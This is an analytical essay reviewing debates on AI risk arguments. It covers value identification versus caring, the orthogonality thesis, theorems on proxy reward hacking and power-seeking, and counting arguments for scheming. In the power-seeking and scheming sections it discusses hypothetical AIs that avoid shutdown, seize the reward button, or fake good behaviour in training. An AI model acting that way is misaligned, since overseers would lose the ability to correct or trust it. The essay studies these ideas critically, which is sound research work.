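The best-known accusation is that people who warn about AI used to say it would not understand human values and now say it will not care about them. Language models made this accusation pressing. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, an imaginary wish-granting machine, moves a woman away from a burning building by blowing it up, whereas a chatbot asked for help with the same fire would recognize that the explosion was not a rescue.

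Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a more careful version of the charge. Matthew Barnett, later one of the three founders of Mechanize, agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. He distinguished three achievements:

- Understanding: the AI has an accurate picture of what people value, though it may keep this to itself or lie about it.
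- Value identification: people have something they can consult that tells them how good an outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
- Caring: the AI acts to bring about the outcomes that people value.

Barnett argued that MIRI had presented both value identification and caring as hard. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, so he thought it was well on the way to solving value identification. He concluded that MIRI should now consider the whole problem easier than before.

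The older texts give him a good deal of support. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

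MIRI's defenders usually cite Bensinger's 2013 reply to Loosemore against Barnett, but some passages in it support Barnett. Bensinger wrote that the problem of meaning might be "ten thousand heterogeneous problems". He also thought it would be "at least as difficult" to program an AI to fully understand the words "Be Friendly!" "as just programming Friendliness into it".

But the same essay says that an unfriendly superintelligence could work out what friendliness is and would not want to become friendly. MIRI's 2017 research agenda makes both points within a few lines. It calls writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", but says that a system that can work them out is not enough, because someone must also build it to pursue them.

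These passages are consistent if we consider timing. Bensinger expected the finished superintelligence to understand us, but too late to help the programmers who wrote its first version. Language models count against that forecast because they handle English well without being superintelligent. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to use language so well so early, and called this "an update to some of our models of AI".

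Yudkowsky answered in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never since 1996 thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. He said that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Barnett replied, correctly, that he had never claimed otherwise, and invited people to compare the answer with the post. Yudkowsky had refuted the crude charge, which Barnett had also rejected.

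In earlier remarks that Barnett quotes, Soares said that "the lion's share" of the problem was pointing a powerful AI at anything at all, and he recalled people saying that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett's argument, however, was about the rest of the problem.

Bensinger said he would count the language ability as a major reason for optimism only if someone could say how to use it to control a superintelligence. One reader suggested that designers no longer need to describe human values in full, because a very short program can ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his point. Another commenter answered that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem.

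The phone call shows that a short route to human values is of little use unless the AI acts on the answer, but it doesn't show that the route is worthless. Others in the thread pointed out that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and know little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI and have access to the same information.

#### What the complexity of values was for

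In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the post about the Outcome Pump, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the example is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce our judgments, and is not about an AI "literally at all". That complexity matters because it affects how much designers have to get an AI to want.

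One reviewer of Barnett's post called it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI. Yudkowsky's note, which does deny it, is accurate about the story itself, since the Pump has no mind. But Yudkowsky also says that the story's point is part of a larger argument, which Barnett disputes.

The complexity of human values could support a general argument for AI failure in two ways. First, it could make those values hard for designers to specify, because they will always leave something out. GPT-4 weakens this argument, since designers can refer to a model's judgments without listing them. Second, complexity could make human values an unlikely result of training. If developers can't control what an AI ends up wanting, and training favours simple goals, then the AI will probably not want anything as complicated as what we want. GPT-4's good answers don't refute this second argument.

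The second argument, however, depends little on complexity and almost entirely on the premise that developers can't control what an AI wants. A goal that takes only 20 bits to write down is one of more than a million of the same length (2^20 = 1,048,576), so a process that nobody controls would probably miss a simple goal too. That premise about control needs evidence about training.

Yudkowsky and Barnett ended up arguing about this premise under the post in 2024. Yudkowsky conceded that a perfect judge of outcomes might simplify some approaches, but he thought they would still be too hard. Something physical, such as a person pressing a button, has to deliver the judge's verdicts to the AI, and the AI could drug the person or seize the button. Barnett expected the supervisors to stay in control, because checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one and they could use tools with no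 goals of their own.

#### Whether training can reach preferences

Bensinger's main argument in 2023 was that "reality bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has bad preferences. A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers decide what training penalizes. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, an AI with bad preferences will be penalized just as surely as one with false beliefs.

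Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose developers want it to make diamonds. Suppose training gives it the goal of calculating digits of pi, along with the belief that making diamonds will help it do so, perhaps because that is what its programmers want. It will then make diamonds and earn the same reward as an AI that wants to make them. The example shows that high reward can't prove an AI has the intended goal. But 1a3orn's doubt was about how often training would produce such a roundabout motive instead of the simple one, and the example doesn't show that.

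Another commenter asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not have any of them. Anyone who says flatly that language models don't care can reasonably be asked this. Vojta Kovarik, who shared much of MIRI's worry, said instead that current models do care about our preferences, and that the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care robustly. Those AIs would have to care about nothing that conflicts with our preferences, behave well in unfamiliar situations, and keep doing so under far more pressure to get results. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that nobody can talk out of their rules, without relying on separate filters.

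"Robustly" could easily become an excuse that covers any good behaviour. Kovarik avoided this by naming an observation that would change his mind.

The texts don't support the crude charge, because people at MIRI had distinguished in print between knowing human values and caring about them long before GPT-4. Barnett's narrower charge mostly succeeds, because people at MIRI had also listed value identification as a difficulty, and in much of the discussion people argued that making an AI care was still difficult without conceding that value identification had become easier. One later reviewer was more direct, writing that "we" had thought in 2007 that safely extracting approximate human values in a convenient form would be impossible, and had learned otherwise by 2023.

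How much solving one part of the problem should matter depends on how the difficulty was divided between the parts. Suppose someone used to think there was a 50 percent chance of solving value identification and, if that worked, a 10 percent chance of making the AI care about those values. The overall chance of success was then 5 percent. If value identification is now solved, it is 10 percent. That person should admit that the chance has doubled, but can still be very worried.

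### Two meanings of "intelligence"

An argument can also contain a switch that is there before anyone objects, if a word changes its meaning between one premise and the next. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim to have found one. They are philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, and they reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
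2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions they use, describes a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

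Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they doubt premise 2, because humans can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to see that it was pointless. They ask why a mind that surpasses ours in everything else could not do the same.

Müller and Cannon doubt premise 1 if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays chess and Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. It would be dangerous only if it could reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what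 the problem is. An AI that can reason like the general should also be able to consider whether winning matters.

They illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++ and a list of fourteen thoughts. They say the argument for existential risk works only if the program can have four of these thoughts, including "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but cannot have the other ten, including "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find the line between the two groups arbitrary.

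The argument depends on which of the fourteen thoughts affect AlphaGo+++'s choices. It doesn't need the arbitrary assumption that AlphaGo+++ can't understand some of them. AlphaGo+++ could understand them all and write a good essay on each. But if it ranks its options only by how often they lead to a win, knowing that world domination causes suffering will not change the ranking.

The program could also reflect on its goal. Suppose it predicts that it will win a million games if it keeps its present goal, and 900,000 if it also starts to care about keeping promises. Its only standard is how many games it wins, so it should keep its goal as it is. Müller and Cannon themselves observe that humans often give up a goal because it conflicts with their other goals, but this program has no other goals.

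They consider a reply like this, which they call moral insight without moral motivation. They treat it as an extra assumption that defenders would have to justify, and say that anyone who made it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. But the reply is very close to the thesis itself, which says that the ability to reason does not settle what the reasoner wants. Defenders had also stated it years earlier. Bensinger did so in 2013, and in 2014 Bostrom discussed how the thesis relates to David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Bostrom thought that Hume's view would support the thesis but that the thesis didn't depend on it.

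The assumption could still be false. Kant and many philosophers since have held that if you really know an act is right, you have some motive to do it. If they are correct about all minds, a superintelligence that was good at ethics would be much less dangerous. But human beings are weak evidence for this. Premise 2 is that any level of intelligence *can* go with any goals, so a critic has to show that a general intelligence with a terrible goal would always revise it. Humans only sometimes revise their goals, and not always for the better.

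In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one of the pair asked LessWrong readers to catch anything Müller and Cannon had missed. In the discussion that followed, they stressed that they were questioning existential risk, not whether AI can be dangerous. They end their paper by saying that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. So a reader who accepts the whole paper can still fear an AI that pursues a bad goal very effectively. Müller and Cannon would say only that such an AI is not a general superintelligence and that controlling it is a different kind of problem.

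### From "possible" to "likely"

Their reconstruction has another gap, even if "intelligence" has a single meaning. If a superintelligence would be beyond our control and *can* have any goal, then it might have one whose pursuit would kill us. The premises don't establish how likely that is. The gap is easy to miss because "poses an existential risk" can mean that a catastrophe is possible or that it is fairly probable.

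*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* calls this move a "switcheroo" and a motte-and-bailey, in which someone argues for an ambitious claim but retreats to a modest, more easily defended one when challenged. Here, the modest claim is that minds with inhuman goals are possible in theory, and the ambitious claim is that we are likely to build a hostile one.

The essay quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that a member of a social species might care about loyalty and reputation, whereas an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". That is a good answer to someone who thinks every intelligent being must be decent, but it doesn't show what an AI will probably care about, especially one trained on the writings of a social species.

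A list of myths about AI risk that circulated on LessWrong shows this shift. Its author says that nobody is certain of doom, and that the claim is only that the chance of AI going bad "isn't low enough that we can ignore it". This is a modest claim about probability. Later, the author answers people who expect intelligent machines to be moral by asking if they would bet humanity's future that none of billions of possible minds is both dangerous and very intelligent.

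Taking that bet would be unwise, but nobody has to, because a dangerous mind can do harm only if someone builds it. Loosemore, who answered the list point by point, replied that people design an AI's motives rather than waiting to find out what they are. He was too sure that people can do this, but he was right that the bet doesn't show how likely a dangerous AI is.

Loosemore also accused the list's author of false modesty. Omohundro, whose paper the author had cited before, wrote that harmful behaviour "will occur" unless special precautions are taken, and Loosemore complained that Omohundro didn't suggest any. This is weak evidence that the author switched claims, because two people can share a worry and disagree about how likely it is. The accusation would be fair against someone who quotes Omohundro to alarm the public and then uses the list to calm critics.

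MIRI tries to fill the gap by arguing that training is too imprecise to give an AI one of the few safe goals. This argument may be wrong, but it is a reason to think that disaster is likely. The orthogonality thesis is then needed only to show that intelligence alone would not save us. The criticism applies only to people who offer the thesis by itself and are content to let readers conclude that disaster is probable.

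### Telling a switch from a clarification

Three questions help to tell an honest repair from a bait-and-switch:

- Had the people making the argument stated the new premise before they heard the objection?
- Is the conclusion as strong as it was before and, if it is weaker, have they said so?
- Does the new premise have support that does not depend on the example the critic refuted?

A premise that fails the first question may still be true. People often find a better argument because a critic refuted the old one, and they should be able to use it as long as they admit that it is new. Failing the other two questions is harder to excuse. Someone who has lost a reason for a conclusion should normally be less confident in that conclusion, unless their confidence never depended on that reason or a better one has replaced it.

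*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why a researcher who is still worried about AI now considers one danger less likely. The danger is that an AI trained purely to predict might turn into an agent with aims of its own. The researcher once put this at 5 to 10 percent and now puts it at 1 to 5 percent, because much larger models have continued to behave like predictors. The post still includes other dangers because the researcher never expected most of the trouble to come from this one.

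The same questions apply to critics. Suppose someone shows that a sensible design would avoid the dopamine drip scenario and concludes that advanced AI will be safe. To get from one failure mode to all of them, the critic needs another premise, that whatever made the drip avoidable also applies to the other failure modes. If the critic never states that premise, they are reasoning in the same way as someone who goes from one frightening story to the claim that every AI will kill us.

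Loosemore's 2014 paper argues that the disaster scenarios all depend on a machine that knows it can make mistakes but must act as though it can't. If he is right that no such machine could become superintelligent, he has refuted every scenario that depends on one, including those nobody has written yet.

According to the list of myths, most of the risk comes from AIs that are indifferent to people or only partly nice, and that pursue some goal while humanity gets in the way. Loosemore went further in his answer to this list, saying that his 2014 paper had already shown the idea to be incoherent. But he needed a new argument, because an indifferent AI can doubt its reasoning without doubting its goal, like the nanny that cares only about brain chemistry.

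## What the general theories of AI failure prove

If the disaster scenarios are illustrations, there should be some general result for them to illustrate. Since 2019, researchers have proved several theorems that might be that result. Some are about AIs that pursue a proxy goal, and others are about AIs that have reasons to gain power. People who expect disaster also make a less formal counting argument, that nearly all the goals an AI could have are bad. None of these depends on the details of a scenario, such as dopamine or smiley faces, so a critic can't answer them by rewriting the story.

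### When a proxy leaves something out

In a simple example, a person values two things, *a* and *b*, and has a fixed budget to divide between them, so that *a* + *b* = 10. The true value of any division is ln *a* + ln *b*. The logarithm rises more slowly as a quantity grows and falls without limit as the quantity nears zero, so the person needs some of both. They tell an AI to maximise *a* and forget to mention *b*.

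| *a* (the proxy) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

An AI that starts at *a* = 1 does some good at first, and the person is no worse off than at the start until *a* passes 9. But between *a* = 5 and *a* = 9.9, the proxy nearly doubles while the true value falls from 3.22 to about −0.01. Raising the proxy another 1 percent lowers the true value by even more than that. The true value falls without limit as *b* nears zero.

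Four assumptions produce this result: the proxy omits *b*, more *a* means less *b*, no amount of *a* makes up for losing all of *b*, and the AI never stops. The result depends on each of them. If the true value were √*a* + √*b*, using up all of *b* would lower it only from 4.47 to 3.16. If it were *a* + *b*, the AI would do no harm. An AI that stopped at *a* = 7 would leave the person with a value of 3.04, more than at the start.

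*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general version. Its model world has L attributes that a person values, and more of each is always better. A physical constraint limits how much of everything the world can contain at once. The AI's proxy depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the AI keeps raising its proxy score until it reaches or approaches the maximum. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, since otherwise the AI could still trade some of it for a better score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome might not be bad.

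Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem assumes, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, for any level of utility, however terrible, the AI will eventually push the person's utility below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever algorithm the AI uses and whichever attributes the designers put in the proxy. For the theorem to apply, it is enough that each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and that some technical conditions hold. Sensitivity here means the value of a little more of an attribute divided by how much of the budget it uses. In the example above, the sensitivity of *a* is 1/*a*.

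This theorem is the closest thing to a proof of Yudkowsky's claim about patches. When designers add a forgotten attribute to the proxy, they block one bad outcome, but the theorem still applies if even one attribute is missing.

The size of the loss depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a service that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because well-being is very hard to measure. As the service optimizes the proxy, total value rises at first, then levels off and drops. The same eventually happens with any other pair. But if none of the four can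 go below zero and the service uses its whole budget, the total always lies between 10 and 20, so the designers can lose at most half of what they value, which would make the product bad but not catastrophic. If the omitted attribute is human survival, however, its minimum is extinction.

The same paper describes ways to avoid this failure. If the AI leaves every omitted attribute as it found it, any gain on the proxy is a real gain, though the AI would have to protect many things that nobody has listed. People can also revise the proxy as they go. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the AI might destroy a lot of *b* for a tiny gain in *a*, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the AI doesn't waste resources, people can keep naming whatever they currently care about most. The person in the example would ask for *a* at first and change the instruction when *a*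 reached 5. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their ability to correct it.

A proxy can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal or move on to its final goal. Reaching the final goal gives a large reward M but commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state. The proxy matches the true reward except that it also gives M/20 for each step at the instrumental goal. Suppose M is 100, the spell lasts 1,000 steps and the ordinary state gives no reward. Under the proxy, an agent that goes for the final goal averages about 0.1 per step, while one that stays put earns 5, so the agent never moves on. Similarly, someone saving for a house might come to enjoy having savings and never buy one. The example needs a large M and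 a long spell, and only evidence about real proxies can show how often they contain this error.

### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were interested in where optimisation ends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any step on the way could make things worse. A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under the true reward, and J₂(π) for the same total under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

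J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. If no two policies are related like this, the proxy is unhackable, and improving it never makes the true result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur, even though it ignores the kitchen. Rounding the values can also be safe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each at 1 is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher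 score for cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom 60 percent of the time, averages 1.6 on both, so it does better on the proxy but worse for its owner.

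Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the system could follow any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that treat every policy alike. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible, or only those with very little randomness, doesn't change this. If the designers can restrict the system to a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but they would still have to find it.

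A reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning, will therefore almost always conflict somewhere with the other things people care about. Skalse and colleagues recommend using such rewards to train a system in a controlled setting, then checking the result before anyone relies on it.

But the theorem doesn't measure how much anyone loses. Suppose the owner values every clean room at 1, while the proxy values the kitchen at 0.99 and the other rooms at 1. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0.99 on the proxy, and a robot that cleans only the attic, 99.5 percent of the time, earns 0.995. Choosing the second robot loses the owner 0.5 percent of the value of one clean room, yet the proxy counts as hackable. The definition also ignores which of the two policies training would reach first. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and score badly on dishes, which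 makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but nobody has to worry that training the robot to wash dishes better will pass through that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

Later researchers have therefore looked for weaker standards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that reward hacking should mean falling below some threshold of true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to just two policies, the best one under a repaired proxy and a reference policy. It proves that the proxy isn't hackable for that pair. This guarantee is much weaker, but it may be the one developers need, since they usually want to know whether a new system is worse than the one it would replace.

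The theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that nearly every proxy *can* lead a system astray, but not how often this happens. The general claim that such AI systems usually fail also requires some account of how training moves from one policy to another.

### Counting the rewards that favour power

People can recover from using a bad proxy as long as they can still change it or switch the AI off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* whether an AI would usually have a reason to stop them from doing so.

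In the simplest case, the AI has two actions. One leads to outcome X, and the other lets it choose between Y and Z. We don't know how the AI values the three outcomes, so we can treat their rewards as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties impossible in practice. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the second action is the right one two times in three. If it offered 99 outcomes instead of two, it would be right 99 times in 100. If X is the state in which someone has switched the AI off, most goals favour staying on, even if nobody gave the AI a wish to survive.

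Turner and colleagues take any reward function and, instead of using random draws, list every way of reassigning its rewards to the states of the world. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six arrangements, and in four of them the second action can lead to the 3. They prove that in larger worlds, if one action's possibilities include a copy of another's, at least as many arrangements favour the former action as favour the latter. "Most reward functions" in this paper means most of these arrangements.

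They also define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on average, over a range of possible rewards. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome has a power of 1/2, and one that can choose between two has a power of 2/3. (That 2/3 is an average reward and has nothing to do with the two-in-three probability.)

Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game in a single final state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. For most ways of assigning rewards, the best policy therefore avoids being caught immediately, even though most of these ways look nothing like the game's real scoring.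 Turner and colleagues suggest that a misbehaving AI may stop its designers from switching it off.

The same result applies to any other state in which an AI could stay forever. A robot will tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, for example, or in any one particular state of world domination. Shutdown is special because an AI that enters it can't leave. The theorem implies that an AI has a reason to keep its options open, but an AI could resist being switched off without trying to take over the world.

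The theorem also makes demanding assumptions: the environment has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and the agent follows the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues say that real systems rarely follow the best possible policy, even when they outperform people. They also say they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others. The agent in the Pac-Man example keeps its options open without reducing anyone else's.

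*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that people could redirect towards different outcomes by changing the settings, including any that decides by the expected utility of outcomes. This answers the objection that no real machine is perfect. But the conclusion is still about most settings, and engineers don't choose settings at random. In the three-outcome case, designers who want the AI to accept shutdown can give X the highest reward, as two of the six arrangements do. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to pick good rewards, but answer that good ones may be hard to find. That could well be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

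### From wanting power to taking it

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the idea on terms that favour the people who are worried. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that a superintelligence's desires are a random pick from all possible desires. He then asks which actions it would be more likely than chance to choose, and finds a bias towards three kinds:

- actions that leave less to chance
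- actions that preserve its present desires
- actions that give it more choices later

He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. The biases he does find may be slight. If an AI has five options and a 25 percent chance of choosing a particular one, that is more than the 20 percent expected by chance, but the AI will probably choose something else.

The three-outcome example illustrates the bias towards later choices. Gallow warns that having more choices isn't the same as having power in the ordinary sense. Someone who inherits a fortune under a contract that dictates how to spend every penny has more resources but no more choices. Power and choices sometimes go together, as when an AI can avoid shutdown by copying itself, but whether they do depends on the particular decision the AI faces.

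Gallow also distinguishes between the value of having something and the wisdom of trying to get it. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to make that much because it would take years and he would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. He calls the move from "power would be useful" to "the AI will go after power" a motte-and-bailey.

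Some people reply that seeking power would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the downsides are small without knowing what the AI wants. His answer is only partly convincing, because a more capable AI is less likely to fail, which makes seeking power less risky whatever its goal is. The milk example still supports him, because the delay matters to that AI however clever it is.

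Other philosophers dispute even some of what Gallow grants. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing at any goal it still has. That seems right once the agent has dropped the goal. But while the agent is deciding, it still judges the change by its old goal, like the imaginary Go program. The argument is therefore better at showing that the change isn't irrational than at predicting that AIs will make it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines two existing accounts of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal and finds that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence.

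Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

- Goal realisation: power and similar things would help agents with many different goals.
- Goal pursuit: many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: many will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

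The argument for existential risk depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that AI systems would pursue their goals in ways that are catastrophic for humanity. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may want power without wanting to wipe out all their rivals. The theorem of Turner and colleagues is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, so it falls well short of establishing catastrophic goal pursuit.

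Another theorem, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015, comes closer to describing a catastrophe. As Thorstad describes it, their AI moves resources around a universe made up of separate regions. It is willing to strip a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. This would seriously endanger anyone living there. But the proof assumes that the AI is indifferent to that region, and a critic like Loosemore would dispute that assumption.

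Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume very little about designers, much as Goertzel objected to talk of random minds, and that a threat with an easy technical fix isn't much of a threat. A defender could say that one threat helps us see how many others could arise, which is close to what the LessWrong commenter told Loosemore. Thorstad replies that unless the defender derives this from the mathematics, the theorem adds nothing to the existing argument. He is right about the power-seeking theorems, but his objection is weaker against the proxy theorem, which covers every incomplete proxy, including those that designers have already patched.

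Thorstad's other two objections are weaker. He revives Loosemore's complaint that the AI is both wise and foolish, because the theorems use the simple tools of reinforcement learning to model a mind able to defeat humanity. But an optimal policy is just the best policy for a given reward, and the theorems don't limit how much thought goes into finding it. A better objection is that the reward function may be too simple to describe what a sophisticated mind wants. Thorstad also points out that the agents in these theorems have no moral motivation and, like Müller and Cannon, asks defenders to justify that assumption. This request is fair, and it brings the argument back to what training does to an AI's goals.

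In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of the convergence thesis and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking.

### Counting the goals an AI could have

People who expect training to go wrong often argue by counting the goals an AI could end up with. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out one such argument in a report on scheming, which is when an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith wrote that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, whereas a schemer could earn the same reward with almost any goal. On this argument, there are more ways to be a schemer, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

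Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that works on new cases has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training cases can do almost anything elsewhere. By the parody's logic, training should produce networks that memorise, because there are more ways to memorise.

In one example, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using only 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that assign a sum to each pair has more than 430 million digits. Of the functions that get those 992 problems right, the share that also get half of the others right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet the network learned to add. Larger networks can represent even more functions that fail on new cases, but they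 usually do better on new cases.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad networks exist by making some. They rewarded a network for poor performance on cases outside its training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training cases and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training started nearby and found a network that got 98.5 percent of new cases right.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for a die because dice are made to land on each face equally often, but training wasn't designed to pick evenly among functions, and it plainly doesn't. The same criticism applies to Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts of a smile and to Turner and colleagues, whose "most" gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight,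 as they acknowledge in a footnote.

Belrose and Pope then estimate the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The parody doesn't support this estimate, because it only removes a reason to expect scheming. They briefly offer reasons to rule scheming out, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour suddenly on a subtle cue. Those reasons would have to be very good to support odds of a thousand to one against scheming.

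In the comments on LessWrong, one defender proposed a better count, which gives simple functions more weight because many more settings of a network's connections produce a simple function than a complicated one. This count correctly predicts that a network will learn to add, but it doesn't predict that an AI will learn good goals. Helpfulness is one of very many possible goals, and an AI clever enough to scheme could do perfectly in training with any of them by giving the right answers until it was free.

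Another commenter asked what counting adds to the argument if simplicity decides the result, and cited an experiment with a video game. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When they put the coin somewhere else in a couple of percent of the training rounds, the program learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those rounds. The defender replied that a program like that is far too simple to scheme, and that counting gives negligible evidence about systems that can't scheme.

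The two sides disagree mostly about timing. If an AI's goals form while it is still too weak to deceive anyone, the addition problem and the coin are good guides, and training will probably give it something close to the goal its designers rewarded. If it can plan and deceive before its goals are fixed, many different goals would earn the same reward, and the examples are less reassuring. We can't determine which comes first by counting possible goals.

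A LessWrong post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Just as "a random chord" has no definite meaning until someone says how the chord is drawn, "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone says how the goal is picked.

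A commenter objected that friendly goals are rare under almost any way of counting that doesn't have friendliness built in. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author suggested that only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems. The commenter partly agreed, saying that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

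### The drip, the smiley faces and trained systems

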